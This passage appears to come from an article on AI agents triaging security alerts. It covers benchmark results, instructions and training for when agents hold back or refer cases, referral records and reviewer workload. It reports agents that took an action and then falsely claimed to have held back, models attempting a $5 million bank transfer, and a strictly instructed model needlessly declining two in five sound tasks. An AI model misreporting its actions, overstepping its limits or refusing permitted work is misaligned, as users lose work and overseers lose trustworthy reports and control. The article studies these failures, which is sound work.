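On the tasks where the agent should have held back, it did so and told the user in about 60% of runs. In another 20%, it went ahead without comment. In 18%, it did nothing harmful but gave the user no sign of a problem. Liu and colleagues count this last outcome as a failure. For triage they are right, because an agent that stalls on an alert without telling anyone is no better than one that hits a limit without reporting it.

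In the remaining 3% of runs, which are the most worrying, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. In a separate group of cases, three models tried to make a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

For the three situations that arise during the work, the researchers also checked whether the agent had seen the problem. In 74% of the failures, a tool result had already shown the problem and the agent carried on, as also happened with the broken search tool. More lookups could have helped only in the 23% of failures where the problem never appeared in the agent's results.

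### Instructions and training

The easiest remedy is an instruction to the agent, and its effect depends on the model. The researchers tried a mild instruction, which allows the agent to ask or decline if something is unclear, and a strict one, which requires it to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to stop if it finds any.

| Model | Pairs right: no instruction | Mild | Strict | Sound tasks needlessly declined: none → strict |
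|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% | 55.6% | 62.9% | 5.4% → 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 47.8% | 58.2% | 7.6% → 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 55.5% | 51.2% | 18.8% → 40.7% |

With one paragraph of instructions, Gemini 3 Flash moved ahead of every uninstructed model in the study, but Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, began turning down two in five sound tasks. The people who wrote the strict wording knew the eight situations in advance, so the wording would probably help less with unforeseen problems. A team should find out whether its agent is too cautious or not cautious enough before adding a sentence about caution.

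Training can make agents better at deciding when to ask a person for help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five essential facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated colleague. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts, but only 39.3% when it had to notice the gaps and ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%, mostly because it seldom asked for the missing facts.

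They score the questions with F1, the same measure as in ALERT-BENCH. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. Here, precision is the share of questions that addressed a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolved by asking. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, for an F1 of 14.5%. Referrals can be scored the same way, with precision as the share of referred cases that needed a person and recall as the share of cases needing a person that the agent referred.

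When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for this score, it asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on. An agent usually has to look into a case before it knows what to ask, so it shouldn't refer the case too early. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the description.

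In *Retry, Switch, or Abstain?*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on customer-service tasks with faulty tools. In some tasks, retrying was enough. In others, one tool stayed broken and the agent had to use a different one. In the rest, no approach worked and the agent should have handed the customer to a person.

Before training, the model handed 52.5% of the solvable tasks that hit a fault to a person, even though it had been given written advice on which tools to use instead. After training, it no longer had that advice and handed over 41.7%. The improvement came from tasks that required a different tool, where success rose from 16.8% to 35.3%. Needless handovers rose slightly on tasks where a retry would have been enough. The comparison is only suggestive, because each version's choices affected which tasks counted in which group.

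The experiment can't show whether the model learned when to hand a task to a person. Its reward gave no credit for a correct handover, and the final test left out the impossible tasks because the benchmark couldn't score them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. Such training could easily teach an agent to hand over tasks less often without teaching it when a handover is right.

### A referral record

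A referral should let the analyst start where the agent stopped. With a note like "Suspicious login, please review", the analyst has to repeat the agent's lookups. A useful referral has a fixed set of fields.

Here is one for a version of the payroll clerk's alert in which the agent skips the second reputation service and tries two other sources. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
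| Current estimate | About a 20% chance of an attack. Of 40 earlier alerts like this one, 8 were attacks. |
| Evidence for an attack | First VPN login on this account (call 2). The clerk has never logged in between midnight and 6 a.m. before (call 2). |
| Evidence against | Approved on the clerk's own phone (call 2). No abuse reports for the address (call 1). |
| Failed lookups | Activity log of the clerk's laptop: timed out twice (calls 3 and 4). |
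| Empty lookups | Holiday calendar: no entry for the clerk (call 5). |
| Open question | Did the clerk make this login, or approve somebody else's? |
| What might settle it | Phone the clerk on the number in the personnel file. The laptop log may also help once it is available. |
| Why the agent stopped | The laptop log is down, and no other lookup can show who logged in. Used 5 of 12 calls. |
| Until somebody decides | Hold any change to bank details in the payroll system. Alert the duty manager at 7 a.m. |

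The estimate comes with its source, so the reviewer can see how rough it is. With 8 attacks in 40 cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 36%. Even 9% is above the 5% threshold, so a more precise estimate wouldn't change the decision to refer.

Failed and empty lookups have separate rows because they mean different things. The laptop log lookup failed, so the log might still contain the answer, and somebody should try it again. The calendar responded, but the lack of an entry proves little if employees often forget to record their holidays. Without these rows, a reviewer could easily assume that the agent had checked the laptop and found nothing wrong.

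The suggested call goes to a phone number in the personnel file because an intruder who controls the account could answer an email. The last row gives a temporary measure for the hours before anyone reads the record, since a referral that waits in a queue until Monday provides no protection over the weekend. The measure should be one that an innocent clerk would hardly notice.

The harness can fill in much of the referral from its own log, including the failed and empty lookups, the number of calls and any rule that ended the search, such as five useless results in a row. The model writes the open question and sorts the evidence. A program like Liu's can then check that each line of evidence cites a real call on the right account. The open question needs no such citation, since it is what the agent couldn't answer.

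The harness can also send a poor referral back to the agent. If the record contains no open question, or suggests a lookup that the agent could run but hasn't tried, the agent gets one chance to correct it. After that, the harness should accept the referral anyway to avoid creating another loop.

### Twenty hours of review or fifty

Every referral takes somebody's time. The table is based on assumptions of 1,000 alerts a day, ten minutes per review and six hours of reviewing in an analyst's working day. The middle row uses the share of alerts that AIDA escalated.

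| Share referred | Reviews a day | Hours | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 120 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 18.4% | 184 | 31 | 5.1 |
| 30% | 300 | 50 | 8.3 |

Few teams can hire more analysts when an agent becomes more cautious and refers more alerts. If a team has 20 hours a day for review and the agent refers 300 alerts, each one gets four minutes. *REFINE* (2026) cites earlier research showing that mental overload makes analysts worse at triage, so the extra referrals can make human review less reliable.

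Suppose ten of the 1,000 alerts are attacks. If the agent refers 12% of alerts, eight of the attacks reach the reviewers, who spend ten minutes on each alert and catch 90% of the attacks they see, or 7.2 a day. If the agent refers 30%, nine attacks reach the reviewers, but they have less time for each alert. If that lowers their success rate below 80%, the team catches fewer attacks than it did at 12%.

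A better record can help as much as fewer referrals. If it saves the analyst the first six minutes of every review, 300 reviews fit into the same 20 hours without rushing the analyst. It can also show that a case doesn't need an analyst. If the open question is usually "Was this you?", an ordinary program could phone the employee first and pass on only the cases where the employee says no or doesn't answer.

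### Finding the needless referrals

A referral is needless if the agent could have settled the case with its own tools and remaining budget. When closing a case, the reviewer can note which evidence decided it. If this is often a lookup the agent could have run but didn't, the team should add the lookup to the agent's instructions or fetch the result in advance. If it is usually a phone call, the referral was right even when the alert was harmless. Counting every referral of a harmless alert as a mistake would encourage the agent to guess again.

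These notes show only the referrals the agent made. To find the ones it missed, somebody also has to review a random sample of the alerts it closed. Reviewing 20 a day takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the team has checked 300 after 15 days and found no attacks, the true share of attacks among closed alerts is probably below 1%. That could still mean up to nine missed attacks among 900 closed alerts, so the team has to keep sampling for months to get a useful estimate of how often the agent misses rare attacks.

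### Reviewers who approve without checking

Human review adds no protection if the reviewer simply agrees with the agent. In the phishing trial described earlier, analysts were less careful about emails that the agent had classified as harmless. An agent that can't settle a case should therefore label it "unresolved" rather than "probably harmless", even if it estimates only a 20% chance of a threat.

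Elastic's one-click button makes agreement the easiest choice. A team can instead make agreeing take at least as much work as checking. It can hide the agent's estimate until the reviewer enters a verdict, so the reviewer can't copy it. It can also require an answer to the open question instead of a tick. A specific answer such as "Clerk confirmed the login by phone at 9:05" can be checked, unlike "looks fine", which fits almost any alert. Both measures lengthen every review, which is easier to justify at 120 referrals a day than at 300.

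Neither measure shows whether reviewers check each case. To find out, a team can mix old attacks with known answers into the queue, much as airport security software adds images of fake weapons to luggage scans. Adding two a day takes 20 minutes and gives about 40 tests in 20 working days. If reviewers close eight of the 40 as harmless, they are missing roughly a fifth of the attacks that reach them, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 36%. The same tests can show whether hiding the estimate or requiring a written answer makes a difference, which isn't certain.
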